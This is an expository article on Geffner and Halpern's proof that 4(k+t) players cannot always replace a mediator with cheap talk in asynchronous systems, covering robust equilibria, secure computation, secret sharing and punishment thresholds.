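# Geffner and Halpern's lower bounds on replacing a mediator in asynchronous systems

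## Mediators, cheap talk and networks without a clock

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted third party who collects private information from a group of players and tells each of them what to do. If messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, the players can be sure of getting the same results by talking among themselves only if fewer than a quarter of them may deviate from the agreed strategy. Ivan Geffner and Joseph Halpern, then both at Cornell University, proved this limit in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*. They released a preprint in April 2021, and the *Journal of the ACM* published the final version in April 2023.

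In the Byzantine agreement problem, each of n agents starts with a 0 or a 1. The honest agents must all output the same value, and if they all started with the same value, they must output that one. A mediator makes this trivial, as Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2019) point out in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*. Everyone sends the mediator a bit, the mediator sends back the majority value, and everyone outputs it.

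Without the mediator, one lying agent out of three can make the other two see different majorities. Suppose agent 1 holds 0 and agent 2 holds 1. Agent 3 tells agent 1 "my bit is 0" and tells agent 2 "my bit is 1", so agent 1 sees a majority for 0 and agent 2 sees a majority for 1. Comparing notes doesn't settle it, because when agent 1 reports that agent 3 claimed a 0, agent 2 can't tell which of them is lying. With a mediator, agent 3 would report its bit only to the mediator, so it couldn't give the other agents conflicting values. If there is also no limit on message delays, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when even one agent may crash, which is a milder fault than lying. Protocols for such networks therefore use randomness, and finish with probability 1 rather than by a deadline.

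### Three games

Agreement in this form involves no payoffs. Studying players who deviate for their own gain requires a game, and replacing a mediator involves three games.

The underlying game is the one whose payoffs the players care about. It is a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information, called their type or input. Chance draws the types from a distribution that everybody knows. Each player sees only their own type and picks one action, possibly at random. Each player's payoff depends on everybody's types and actions.

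In the mediator game, the same players can exchange messages with a mediator before they act. The mediator has no payoff and follows a strategy that everyone knows. Honest players talk only to the mediator, though deviators may also talk to each other. The cheap-talk game has no mediator, so the players send messages to one another. Economists call this talk cheap because it is free and binds nobody. In both games, a player may act in the underlying game at any moment, but only once. Messages affect payoffs only through the actions they lead to.

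The question is whether, given an equilibrium of the mediator game, the cheap-talk game has an equilibrium of the same quality that leads to the same actions.

### Equilibria that withstand coalitions

Nash equilibrium, the usual standard, requires only that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. It doesn't protect against several players who change strategy together, or against a player whose behavior no payoff in the model explains. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues addressed both problems in the 2006 paper *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, and Geffner and Halpern build on their definitions.

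Let σ be a strategy profile, that is, one strategy for each player. Write uᵢ(σ) for player i's expected payoff when everyone follows σ. Write uᵢ(σ, S→τ) for i's expected payoff when the players in a set S switch to some other strategies τ while the rest stay with σ. The profile σ is t-immune if, for every set T of at most t players and every τ,

uᵢ(σ, T→τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every player i outside T.

In other words, t players cannot hurt anyone else, even if they don't care about their own payoffs. Whether this is achievable depends on the underlying game as much as on the mediator. Suppose everyone gets 1 if all n players choose the same bit, and 0 otherwise. A single malicious player can then ruin the outcome for everyone, whatever the mediator does. If everyone instead gets 1 as long as at least n−1 players choose the same bit, a single deviating player does no harm. Results about replacing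 mediators therefore start from an equilibrium that is already robust when the mediator is present.

Resilience is about the players who deviate for gain. The profile σ is (k,t)-resilient if, for every non-empty set K of at most k players, every set T of at most t other players, and every τ,

uᵢ(σ, K∪T→τ) ≤ uᵢ(σ, T→τ) for at least one player i in K.

The right-hand side is what player i would get by staying honest while the members of T misbehave in the same way, not the equilibrium payoff. The rational players in K therefore cannot all gain by deviating, even with malicious players helping them. A profile that is both t-immune and (k,t)-resilient is a (k,t)-robust equilibrium.

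A strong version requires the second inequality to hold for every player in K, so that no member of the coalition gains. Later papers call this "strongly resilient", but Abraham and colleagues called it just "resilient" in their 2006 paper. They wanted to cover coalitions that a single player runs for their own benefit, for example by hijacking other machines on a network, making threats or promising side payments. Geffner and Halpern prove their bound for both versions.

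If k = 1 and t = 0, there are no malicious players and K has a single member. The definition then requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so a (1,0)-robust equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

Game theorists include malicious players, who need not intend sabotage, mainly because designers do not know everyone's payoffs. In 2006 Abraham and colleagues gave the example of file-sharing networks such as Kazaa and Gnutella. Sharing files there uses bandwidth and risks a lawsuit, while what you can download depends only on what others share, so by ordinary reasoning nobody should share. Nearly 70 percent of Gnutella users shared nothing, but others did share, and the top 1 percent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Perhaps they enjoyed providing for everybody. Other players have faulty computers or, as Geffner and Halpern add, don't understand how the system works.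 A designer who cannot list all these motives can still plan for the worst that t such players might do.

### The scheduler

In a synchronous system, the players share a clock and communicate in rounds, so if a message has not arrived by the end of its round, the recipient knows it was never sent. In an asynchronous system, each pair of players has a private channel, and recipients always know who sent a message. Every message eventually arrives, but it can take any length of time, so a player who is still waiting for a message can't conclude that it was never sent.

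We can treat all the delays as the work of a single adversary, the scheduler. At each step the scheduler chooses which player moves next and which of the messages in transit to that player arrive just before the move. It must eventually deliver every message and keep giving turns to every player still in the game. It sees who sends messages to whom, and when, but not their contents.

That last restriction protects the honest players less than one might hope. In their 2019 paper, Abraham and colleagues show that deviators and the scheduler can work as a team, although no channel connects them. There are finitely many possible messages, so the deviators can number them. After sending message number j, a deviator sends itself j empty messages, and the scheduler counts these to identify the real message. To get information from the scheduler, a deviator sends itself (n+1)² empty messages, and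 the scheduler delivers exactly (n+1)a + b of them to report that player a has just written to player b. A protocol that must work against every scheduler must also work against one that uses this code, even though no real network delays its traffic this way. One may therefore treat the deviators and the scheduler as a single adversary, which consists of the set T of deviators, their joint strategy and the scheduler's strategy.

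Suppose a player has heard from everyone except player 4. Player 4 may be a deviator who will never send a message, or an honest player whose message the scheduler is delaying. The waiting player can't tell which, however long they wait, because message delivery has no deadline. If up to k+t players may deviate, all of them may stay silent, so a player who insists on hearing from more than n−(k+t) players, including themselves, may wait forever.

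So every player has to be ready to proceed with messages from only n−(k+t) players. But the missing players may all be honest and slow, and the deviators may all be among those who have been heard from. With four players and one possible deviator, a player has to act on what three of them say, and one of the three may be lying. Much of the clock's value in a synchronous system is that it exposes a deviator who stays silent. Without a clock, the scheduler can delay an honest player's messages while the deviator lies, and the others cannot tell that anything is wrong.

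Some players may also wait forever for a message that nobody sent. Geffner and Halpern give such a player a default action, specified as part of the game. Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart instead let players leave something like a will, which states what they want to do if the talking never ends. In 2019 Abraham and colleagues considered both approaches and found each reasonable in some settings. A will makes sense if someone is around to execute it. But if a malicious player can stop another player from ever moving, it seems odd to let that player move after the conversation is over. The lower bound holds under either convention.

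The scheduler also complicates the definition of equilibrium. The inequalities above compare expected payoffs, which one could calculate by averaging over the patterns of delays if one knew how likely each pattern was, but usually nobody does. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat each scheduler separately. Once the scheduler's strategy is fixed, all remaining uncertainty has probabilities attached, and the result is an ordinary game. They require the inequalities to hold in every such game. Game theorists call this an ex post equilibrium. A player who learned the scheduler's strategy beforehand would still have no reason to deviate. This standard is demanding, but a mediator often makes it possible to meet.

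### What it takes to replace the mediator

With a clock, it is easy to define when a cheap-talk strategy implements a mediator's strategy. For each combination of types, both strategies must give the same probability distribution over the players' actions.

Without a clock, the outcome can depend on the scheduler even when there is a mediator. Geffner and Halpern give a small example in a companion paper, *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems*. Two agents hold the inputs 0 and 1 and send them to a mediator, who forwards whichever message arrives first to both agents. Both then output what they receive. The scheduler determines whether that is 0 or 1, even though everyone is honest. A mediator's strategy therefore produces a set of distributions, one for each scheduler, rather than a single distribution, and an implementation has to match that set in some sense.

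The two main papers differ on what it means for cheap talk to replace the mediator. In 2019 Abraham and colleagues required the set of possible distributions over actions to be the same with cheap talk as with the mediator. Geffner and Halpern require only that every distribution that can arise from cheap talk also be possible with the mediator. For every combination of types and every scheduler in the cheap-talk game, some scheduler in the mediator game must produce the same distribution over actions. The mediator-game scheduler can be different for each combination of types.

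The half that they drop matters in practice. Suppose that n agents want to know which of them has the fastest internet connection. Each agent pings a server, which plays the mediator, and the server announces whose ping came first. A protocol in which nobody sends anything and everybody outputs "agent 1" passes the one-way test, because under some scheduler agent 1's ping does arrive first. But nobody would accept it as a replacement for the server. Geffner and Halpern use this example to argue that protocol designers should want both halves.

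For an impossibility result, the laxer requirement is preferable, because players who cannot meet it cannot meet the strict one either. The 2023 theorem therefore also rules out implementations in the 2019 sense, so the difference between the definitions leaves no gap between what the two papers prove.

### Computing without revealing

The proof of the bound draws on an older problem from cryptography, in which n agents want to compute a function f of their inputs, but only agent i knows the input xᵢ. A protocol t-securely computes f if, with up to t malicious agents, the honest agents get the correct output and the malicious ones learn nothing about the honest agents' inputs beyond what the output reveals. The problem has no payoffs, and a malicious agent may do anything.

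Suppose four people want to know their average salary without telling each other what they earn. Someone who earns 70 and claims to earn 90 looks just like an honest person who earns 90, and no protocol can correct for that. Without a clock, the group may also have to finish without the input of someone who is merely slow. A sensible definition of a "correct" answer has to include the answers that result in both cases and rule out anything worse.

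In 1993, Ben-Or, Canetti and Goldreich described the most that an adversary could do if the agents had a mediator, and required that no adversary achieve more against the actual protocol. Geffner and Halpern call the hypothetical adversary in the mediator setting an ideal adversary and write it as (T, h, c, O).

- T is the set of malicious agents.
- h is a function that replaces their true inputs with the ones they pretend to have.
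- c chooses a set C of at least n−t agents, whose inputs will count.
- O determines what the malicious agents output at the end.

The functions h and c depend only on the malicious agents' inputs and a shared random string, so the adversary cannot exclude an honest agent because of that agent's input. Let y be the list of inputs after h has made its replacements. Every honest agent outputs the pair (C, f_C(y)), where f_C is f with a default value in place of each input from outside C. A malicious agent's output may depend only on the malicious agents' inputs, the random string and the value f_C(y).

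In the salary example, suppose the true figures are 40, 50, 60 and 70, and only agent 4 is malicious. Let 0 be the default, and let f average the non-zero entries. Agent 4 claims 90, and the scheduler delays agent 3 until the computation is over, so C = {1, 2, 4} and f averages 40, 50 and 90. All three honest agents, including agent 3, output the set {1, 2, 4} and the value 60. The true average is 55, but the definition accepts 60 because an adversary could have produced the same result with a mediator. Agent 4 can work out from the output that agents 1 and 2 earn 90 between them, but it must not learn how the 90 is divided.

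The formal definition requires the honest agents to finish with probability 1 against every real adversary with at most t malicious agents. For each such adversary, there must also be an ideal adversary with the same set T that yields exactly the same distribution over everyone's outputs for all inputs. The function O makes this a guarantee of secrecy. If agent 4 had discovered agent 1's salary, agent 4 could output it. That output would then vary with agent 1's salary even when the average stayed the same, which no permissible O allows.

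This definition, too, applies in only one direction, sometimes with odd results. Geffner and Halpern imagine a legislature voting remotely on a bill that needs 90 percent support, where missing votes count as votes against it. If the protocol must tolerate malicious behaviour by a quarter of the members, one in which nobody votes and everybody declares the bill rejected is perfectly secure, because the scheduler could have made the bill fail anyway by delaying a quarter of the votes.

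With a mediator, secure computation is easy. The agents send in their inputs, and the mediator waits for n−t of them, applies f and sends everyone the result. A protocol that reveals an honest agent's input fails as a secure computation even if the information is useless, whereas a robust equilibrium fails only if somebody can use the leak to profit or do harm. A protocol that successfully replaces the mediator may therefore still fail to compute f securely, so a limit on secure computation does not carry over directly to replacing mediators. To connect the two, Geffner and Halpern design games in which leaks affect payoffs, and they use a slightly weaker guarantee, t-strict secure computation, which covers only groups of exactly t malicious agents.

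## How many players are needed, with and without a clock

Abraham and colleagues proved in 2019, by constructing a protocol, that more than 4(k+t) players can always replace a mediator without a clock. Geffner and Halpern later proved that 4(k+t) or fewer players sometimes cannot.

If k+t+1 < n ≤ 4(k+t), then some mediator game for n players has a (k,t)-robust equilibrium that no (k,t)-robust equilibrium of the cheap-talk game implements. The same is true if both equilibria are required to be strongly (k,t)-robust.

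Geffner and Halpern mention only the upper end of the range in their abstract. The lower end excludes groups in which all but one player may deviate. For small n, the proof relies on deviators getting two honest players to act inconsistently, but when n = k+t+1, k+t deviators leave only one honest player. So the theorem doesn't cover a two-player game in which one player may deviate.

The theorem also shows only that, for each n in the range, at least one equilibrium with a mediator can't be achieved without one, though many others can. For example, if a mediator ignores its messages and always tells everyone to play the same fixed action, the players can do that without communicating. Twelve players with three possible deviators may well be able to replace their particular mediator, but no one can guarantee this without examining the game.

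With more than 4(k+t) players, no such inspection is necessary. The 2019 protocol works for every robust equilibrium, and the players needn't know one another's payoffs, because the same protocol stays robust under any payoffs that make the original equilibrium robust. The convention for players who wait forever doesn't matter either, since with probability 1 nobody does. The bound is therefore tight, because 4(k+t)+1 players are always enough and 4(k+t) are sometimes too few.

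### The thresholds with a clock

In a synchronous system the threshold falls to n > 3(k+t). Abraham and colleagues showed in 2006 that this many players can implement any (k,t)-robust equilibrium within a fixed number of rounds, again without knowing the payoffs. The matching lower bounds come from Abraham, Dolev and Halpern's *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007), presented at a conference in 2008.

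Two theorems in the 2008 paper cover the range 2(k+t) < n ≤ 3(k+t). Theorem 3 concerns unknown payoffs. For some mediator game, no single cheap-talk strategy is robust under all the payoffs that make the mediator's equilibrium robust. Players who know the payoffs might still design a protocol to fit them, but Theorem 4 rules this out for some games in which the honest players cannot punish deviators. In those games, no implementation exists even if deviators may gain a sufficiently small amount ε.

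Both proofs show that a successful implementation would solve an unsolvable Byzantine agreement problem. The asynchronous proof needs a different source of impossibility when n is between 3(k+t) and 4(k+t), because agreement itself is possible in asynchronous systems when n > 3(k+t).

### Where the extra players come from

A rough count explains the numbers 3 and 4. Let d = k+t be the largest possible number of deviators. Protocols of this kind often protect a secret by using Adi Shamir's method to split it into shares. Someone chooses a random polynomial p of degree d with p(0) equal to the secret, and gives player i the share p(i). Any d players who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret, but d+1 correct shares determine it.

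Suppose a player holds m shares, at most d of them false. The true polynomial passes through at least m−d of these points. Any other polynomial of degree d meets the true one in at most d places, so it can match at most d correct shares and d false ones, or 2d in all. The player can pick out the true polynomial if m−d > 2d, that is, if m ≥ 3d+1.

With a clock, m = n, because every player's share is due by the end of the round. If a deviator sends nothing, the others know whose share to ignore. Without a clock, a player can count on hearing from only n−d players, and d of those may lie, so the condition becomes n−d ≥ 3d+1, or n ≥ 4d+1.

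When d = 1, the line p(x) = 2 + x can encode the secret p(0) = 2. (Real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a prime.) Players 1 to 4 hold the shares 3, 4, 5 and 6, but player 3 claims to hold 7. The points from players 1, 2 and 4 lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the points, so the secret is recovered as 2. If the scheduler delays player 4's share, only the values 3, 4 and 7 remain. Each pair of points then gives a different line, and the secret could be 2, 1 or −2. With a fifth player, four shares would still arrive if one were delayed.

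This argument gives intuition for the lower bound but doesn't prove it. A player could keep collecting shares after the first n−d, and a cleverer protocol might not use polynomials at all. To prove the bound, Geffner and Halpern have to rule out every possible protocol.

### Two numerical examples

If k = 1 and t = 0, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With a clock, four players are always enough to replace the mediator, as Imre Bárány and Françoise Forges had shown by the early 1990s. Without a clock, four players cannot replace the mediator in some equilibria, and five are needed to guarantee that it can be replaced.

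Let k = 2 and t = 1, so that two players may deviate for gain and one may be malicious. The table gives the smallest number of players for which a guarantee exists under various assumptions. An ε-implementation may produce a distribution slightly different from the mediator's. An m-punishment strategy lets the other players leave any group of up to m deviators worse off than in equilibrium.

| What the players want and have | With a clock | Without a clock | Have researchers proved the threshold tight? |
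|---|---|---|---|
| Exact implementation, no further assumptions | n > 3k+3t: 10 players | n > 4k+4t: 13 players | Yes, in both cases |
| Exact implementation, with a (k+t)-punishment strategy and known payoffs | n > 2k+3t: 8 players | n > 3k+4t: 11 players | Only with a clock |
| ε-implementation, with bounded payoffs | n > 3k+3t: 10 players | n > 3k+3t: 10 players | Yes, in both cases |
| ε-implementation, with a (2k+2t)-punishment strategy and known payoffs | n > 2k+3t: 8 players | n > 2k+3t: 8 players | No |

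The synchronous entries in the last two rows come from the exact protocols above them, because an exact implementation is also an ε-implementation. Both asynchronous entries with punishment also require that players can leave instructions for what happens if they wait forever.

All four rows assume only private channels between players. Abraham and colleagues' 2008 paper describes other tools that reduce the numbers further when there is a clock and a tolerance of ε. A channel on which everybody hears the same announcement lowers the threshold to n > 2k+2t, or 7 players in the example. Cryptography lowers it to n > k+3t, or 6 players. If the players also have a trusted directory of public keys, n > k+t is enough, or 4 players.

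### Allowing a small error

For exact implementation, a missing clock costs k+t extra players. If the players accept a small error, it costs none.

In 2019 Abraham and colleagues measured the error by adding up, over all combinations of actions, the difference between each combination's probabilities in the cheap-talk game and the mediator game. In an ε-implementation, every scheduler in the cheap-talk game has a counterpart in the mediator game that keeps this sum to at most ε for every combination of types, and the same holds in the other direction. They also relaxed robustness, requiring only that malicious players can't reduce anyone else's payoff by ε or more and that rational deviators can't all gain ε or more.

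The theorem requires a bound on payoffs because even a small chance of error can matter when payoffs differ greatly. Let M be the largest possible difference between two payoffs, and suppose the protocol fails with probability at most ε′. Each player's expected payoff then differs from its value in the mediator game by at most ε′M. The gain from deviating is the difference between two expected payoffs, so errors can increase it by at most 2ε′M. If M is 1,000 and gains must stay below 1, an error probability below 1 in 2,000 is small enough. The players need to know M, but no other details of the payoffs.

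The protocol builds on 1994 work by Ben-Or, Kelmer and Rabin and needs n > 3(k+t) players. Geffner and Halpern point out that nobody can improve on this, because Theorem 4 of the 2008 paper rules out a general ε-implementation with fewer players when there is a clock. Removing the clock can't make the problem easier, since players with a clock can always run an asynchronous protocol.

The 2008 paper uses ε only to limit how much deviators can gain, while the 2019 paper also uses it to allow for error in the distribution of actions. Geffner and Halpern nevertheless apply the earlier bound to protocols with a small probability of error.

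So the extra k+t players make the match with the mediator exact rather than approximate. In the running example without a clock, 10 players can come as close to the mediator as they like, but they need 13 to be sure of matching it exactly. A designer who can accept one failure in a billion runs may reasonably decide not to add the other three players.

### Punishing players who stay silent

Punishment makes silence unattractive to anyone who cares about their payoff.

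Let ρ be a set of actions, one for each player, in a game with a given mediator equilibrium. The actions ρ form an m-punishment strategy if, for every group K of at most m players, each member of K expects a strictly lower payoff than in equilibrium when everyone outside K plays ρ. This must hold whatever the members of K do, even if they share their types. Finding such actions requires knowing the payoffs, because a threat doesn't deter players who would benefit from it.

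The players need a way to carry out the threat if the conversation never ends. Abraham and colleagues use wills, which Aumann and Hart proposed. Each honest player leaves an instruction to play their part of the punishment if they wait forever, so a rational player who blocks the conversation is punished. If the rules of the game assign a default action instead, the players can't make this threat unless the default action is itself a punishment.

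If any honest player gets stuck, all of them must, because too few may remain to punish anyone if some have already acted. In the 2019 protocol, a player who finishes the computation broadcasts an "OK" and acts only after 3(k+t)+1 players have broadcast one. At least 2(k+t)+1 of these players are honest, and the underlying protocol guarantees that once that many honest players have finished, the other honest players will finish too. So either all the honest players act or none does.

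This rule explains the threshold. The t malicious players may stay silent because they don't care about punishment, but the k rational players now have a reason to take part, so at least n−t OKs arrive. The players finish if n−t ≥ 3(k+t)+1, which is equivalent to n > 3k+4t.

One complication is that the punishment only has to be worse than equilibrium on average. Abraham and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses 0, 1 or "stop". If at least k+1 players choose "stop", everyone gets 1.1. Otherwise, everyone gets 1 if the remaining players all choose 0, 2 if they all choose 1, and nothing if they disagree. The mediator tosses a fair coin b and tells everyone to choose b. This gives each player 1.5 on average, so choosing "stop", which gives 1.1, looks like a punishment.

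But suppose that the mediator first sends each player i the remainder of a + bi after division by 2, where a is another random bit. A single player learns nothing about b from this number, but players 1 and 2 can add their two numbers and work out b before the mediator announces it. If b is 0, they get 1 by cooperating and 1.1 if the conversation breaks down, so they go silent. The conversation then never finishes, and they get the 1.1 through the actions specified in the other players' wills.

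The remedy is to imitate a mediator who reveals less. Abraham and colleagues show how to replace any mediator of the kind they consider with one who essentially tells each player only which action to take, and does so at the very end. Until then, the coalition has no information that could make punishment attractive. The replacement leads to the same outcomes and preserves robustness.

With a clock, players who rely on punishment may no longer be able to limit the length of the conversation. The 2008 paper proves this for 2k+3t < n ≤ 3k+3t with a game about a secret bit. In the three-player version, everyone gets 1 if all three name the bit correctly. A player who names it wrongly gets −3, and one who names it correctly while somebody else fails gets 2. If the conversation must end by a known round, there is a last round in which someone may still need information. Another player can then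 send a misleading message and still learn the secret, without risking punishment. The protocol that works has a finite expected length but no fixed maximum.

### What remains unsettled about punishment

Theorem 5 of the 2008 paper shows that the punishment threshold is tight when there is a clock. If k+2t < n ≤ 2k+3t, some equilibrium with a (k+t)-punishment strategy has no implementation, even for a small positive ε.

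Without a clock, nobody has proved a lower bound that matches the threshold n > 3k+4t. Geffner claims matching lower bounds for most of the results in the 2021 doctoral thesis *Implementing Mediators with Cheap Talk*. But Geffner and Halpern still list this case as an open problem in their 2023 paper, and no later proof seems to have settled it. For k = 2 and t = 1, the synchronous bound rules out a general guarantee for 7 players, and the asynchronous protocol works for 11 or more. Whether a general guarantee is possible for 8, 9 or 10 players remains undecided.

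The main theorem doesn't help here, because its games needn't contain a punishment. With 11 or 12 players, they can't contain one of the required kind, because the players could then use the 2019 protocol to replace the mediator, which the theorem proves is impossible.

The last row of the table requires a (2k+2t)-punishment strategy. This is a much stronger assumption, because the punishment has to work against twice as many players as may deviate. In the example with 8 players, any two must be able to leave the other six worse off. The rule about waiting for OKs isn't available here, since the reliable broadcast it relies on needs n > 3(k+t). Some honest players may therefore act while others get stuck, which is presumably why the punishment has to work without the help of those who have already acted.

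Theorem 5 has the same threshold, n > 2k+3t, but doesn't prove that the bound in this row is tight, because it concerns games with a (k+t)-punishment strategy. With that stronger threat, fewer players might be enough.

### Equilibria without empty threats

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose Alice says she will destroy the world unless Bob gives her a dollar. Bob pays, Alice spares the world, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But if Bob refused, Alice would have no reason to destroy the world.

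Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, excludes such cases. It specifies what players believe at every point in the game, including points they never expected to reach, and requires their behavior to be optimal given those beliefs. This requirement is sensible for cheap talk, where a protocol must specify how players react when someone breaks the rules.

Requiring sequential equilibrium instead of Nash equilibrium doesn't raise the thresholds when there are no malicious players. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2024) proves that n > 3k players suffice with a clock and n > 4k without one. The lower bounds for Nash equilibrium still apply, so both thresholds are tight. Dino Gerardi showed in 2004 that five players are enough for a single deviator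 in a synchronous system, and the new result reduces that to four.

The hard part is finding beliefs that support the equilibrium after someone has cheated. Geffner and Halpern use what they call k-paranoid beliefs. Whenever a coalition of at most k players sees evidence of cheating, its members believe that the culprits sent false messages only to them, and that everyone else is still being honest with one another. The coalition then expects the remaining players to carry on with the equilibrium whatever it does, so it has no reason to abandon its own part. They prove that consistent k-paranoid beliefs exist for every cheap-talk strategy, so they can upgrade the earlier Nash protocols without designing new ones.

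## Turning a secret computation into a game

To prove that 4(k+t) players are sometimes too few, Geffner and Halpern need to find a mediator that no conversation among the players can replace. They can't check every possible conversation, so they use an impossibility result from cryptography. In the journal version of their paper, *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems with Rational and Malicious Agents*, they build a game around an arbitrary function f. Players who replace the mediator in this game also compute f securely, so if no protocol can compute f securely, no conversation can replace the mediator.

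The construction works for n > 2(k+t), but it yields a bound only if some function f cannot be securely computed. Majority vote is such a function when there are between 3(k+t) and 4(k+t) players, but smaller groups need a different game.

### Why the older bound doesn't carry over

Cryptographers already knew that 4t agents in an asynchronous system cannot t-securely compute every function. The obvious way to use this result is to take a function f that they cannot compute and build a game in which players report its value. Honest players get 1 if they all report the same valid value and 0 otherwise, while players who declare themselves rational get 1 if they disrupt the result. With a mediator who collects the inputs and announces the value, the game has a robust equilibrium. If every robust replacement for this mediator computed f securely, the earlier bound would complete the proof.

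A protocol can replace the mediator without being a secure computation. Suppose n > 4(k+t), so that a secure protocol exists, and the players run it and then broadcast their inputs. Geffner and Halpern point out that this is still a robust equilibrium, because the payoffs depend only on the reported values and nobody can profit from knowing the inputs. But it is not a secure computation, because every player learns everyone else's input.

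Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, avoided a similar problem by strengthening the requirement on the protocol, which must preserve the equilibrium in every game where the players would willingly use the mediator, including games where computation is costly. If the protocol leaks player i's information to player j, then in some game j benefits from the leak and i refuses to take part. Lower bounds on secure computation therefore apply directly to such protocols.

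That rules out a single protocol for all games, but players of one particular game might still design a protocol for it. Halpern and Pass note that the older lower bounds may not apply to protocols for a narrower class of games. Geffner and Halpern want to rule out tailor-made protocols too, so they need one game in which every relevant leak affects somebody's payoff.

### A bet on everyone's inputs

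Geffner and Halpern solve this by letting the players bet on the inputs, which are drawn uniformly at random from all possible combinations. Each player reports the value of f and either guesses the full list of inputs or writes ⊥ to make no guess.

Let p be the chance of guessing right for someone who knows only the output and their own inputs. A correct guess pays 1/p − 1 and a wrong one costs 1. If the player's actual chance of being right is q, the bet is worth

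q(1/p − 1) − (1 − q) = q/p − 1.

Suppose four lists of inputs are still possible, so p = 1/4, and a correct guess wins 3 while a wrong one loses 1. Without a leak, the bet is worth 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0. If a leak raises the chance of a correct guess to 1/2, the bet is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1. A larger prize would tempt players to guess even without a leak, and with a smaller one, players would gain nothing by guessing after some leaks.

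*Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, by Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, had already used guessing games to express secrecy as an equilibrium. It considers two parties who can deviate only by quitting. One party's input is equally likely to be either of two values that lead to the same output, and that party gets a low payoff if the other guesses the input correctly. The protocol is secret exactly when never quitting is an equilibrium in all such games, up to the small errors that cryptography allows. Geffner and Halpern must handle coalitions whose members can lie as well as quit, which complicates the guessing game in three ways.

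### Hidden partners, false inputs and sabotage

A coalition member can tell a partner its own input while its visible behavior remains honest. If that input is a random bit and the output reveals nothing about it, sharing it doubles the partner's chance of guessing the full list. The bet is then worth 1 even though the protocol has leaked nothing. The payoffs can't correct for this, because the actions would be the same if the member had kept its input secret and the partner had guessed correctly by luck.

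Geffner and Halpern therefore count a bet only if exactly k+t players place it and all guess the same list. Honest players never bet, and at most k+t players deviate, so if k+t players bet, all the others are honest.

Deviators can also lie about their inputs to learn more from the output. Take three players with random bits and one possible deviator, and let f(x) = (1−x₁)(1−x₂)(1−x₃), which is 1 if everyone holds 0 and 0 otherwise. Suppose player 1 holds 1. If player 1 is honest and everyone's input counts, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the other two bits, so p = 1/4.

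If player 1 claims to hold 0, the output is 1 with probability 1/4, and player 1 then knows that both other bits are 0. Otherwise three combinations remain, and a guess is right one time in three. The overall chance of a correct guess is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. If the prize were based on player 1's true input, lying would be worth 1, and even the mediator's strategy would not be an equilibrium.

The prize must therefore depend on the input that player 1 claimed. After an output of 1, p is 1 and a correct guess earns nothing. After an output of 0, p is 1/3, a correct guess wins 2 and a wrong one loses 1, so the bet has an expected value of 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0.

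But payoffs in the underlying game depend only on types and actions, not on what players told the mediator, so the actions have to encode the claimed inputs without revealing them to the deviators. Shamir's secret sharing does this with polynomials of degree k+t. Each player's action includes one share of every input used in the computation. The k+t deviators hold one share too few to learn anything, but because n > 2(k+t), the honest players hold enough shares to determine every input. The payoffs can depend on all these shares, even though no player sees them all during play.

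The published formula for p mistakenly uses the probability of the true list of inputs given the claimed ones, which is zero whenever a bettor has lied. The argument works if the guess and p concern only the honest players' inputs, as the surrounding explanation suggests.

Finally, malicious players may want to do harm rather than profit. If k = 0, robustness only forbids deviators from lowering other players' payoffs, so a leak that enriched the deviators would be allowed. Every player therefore declares itself good (G), rational (R) or malicious (M). The bet affects the bettors' own payoffs if at least one of them declares R, and the other players' payoffs if all the bettors declare M.

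### The complete payoffs

An action consists of a label, the set C of players whose inputs counted, the value of f, the shares and a guess. A result is valid if, for some group of k+t players, all the other players declare the label G, make no guess, and report the same set C and the same value. The shares must also fit, and f must be able to produce that value if the players in the group had chosen their inputs freely and everyone outside C had the default input 0.

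| Result and declarations | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Invalid result, at least one player declares R | Everyone gets 1 |
| Invalid result, nobody declares R | Everyone gets −1 |
| Valid result, k+t players bet on the same list and at least one of them declares R | Each bettor gets 1/p − 1 if right and −1 if wrong; the others get 0 |
| Valid result, k+t players bet on the same list and all of them declare M | Each non-bettor gets 1 − 1/p if the bettors are right and 1 if they are wrong; the bettors get 0 |
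| Any other valid result | Everyone gets 0 |

When p = 1/4 and there is no leak, a malicious bet makes each of the others lose 3 with probability 1/4 and gain 1 otherwise, for an average of 0. If a leak raises the chance of that loss to 1/2, they each lose 1 on average.

### With the mediator, nobody gains

Once at least n−(k+t) inputs have arrived, the mediator computes f and draws the random polynomials. It then sends each player a complete action, with the label G and no guess. Honest players play the action they receive.

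Deviators can't make the result invalid, because the honest players' actions always fit together. They can bet, but they learn nothing from their shares. They also learn nothing from the set C, because the adversary chooses whom to delay without knowing the honest inputs. Their chance of guessing right is at most p, so betting earns them nothing on average. A malicious bet also does the others no harm on average. The mediator's strategy is therefore a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, and everyone's expected payoff is 0.

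### Without the mediator, robustness requires secrecy

Suppose that some robust equilibrium of the cheap-talk game implements the mediator's strategy. Geffner and Halpern first show that no coalition of k+t players can ever make the result invalid. If k > 0 and a coalition had some chance of doing so, its members could send the same messages but declare R at the end and make no guess. They would each get 1 if the result was invalid and 0 otherwise, so all of them would expect to gain.

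Resilience compares this with what the rational members would get if only the malicious ones misbehaved. If the malicious members could spoil the result alone, the rational ones might gain nothing by joining in. But the malicious members could then declare M and lower everyone's payoff by 1, which would violate immunity. The same argument covers the case k = 0.

Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an invalid result would break the equilibrium. An equilibrium that allows gains of up to ε could still hold, so this argument doesn't conflict with the approximate protocols for more than 3(k+t) players.

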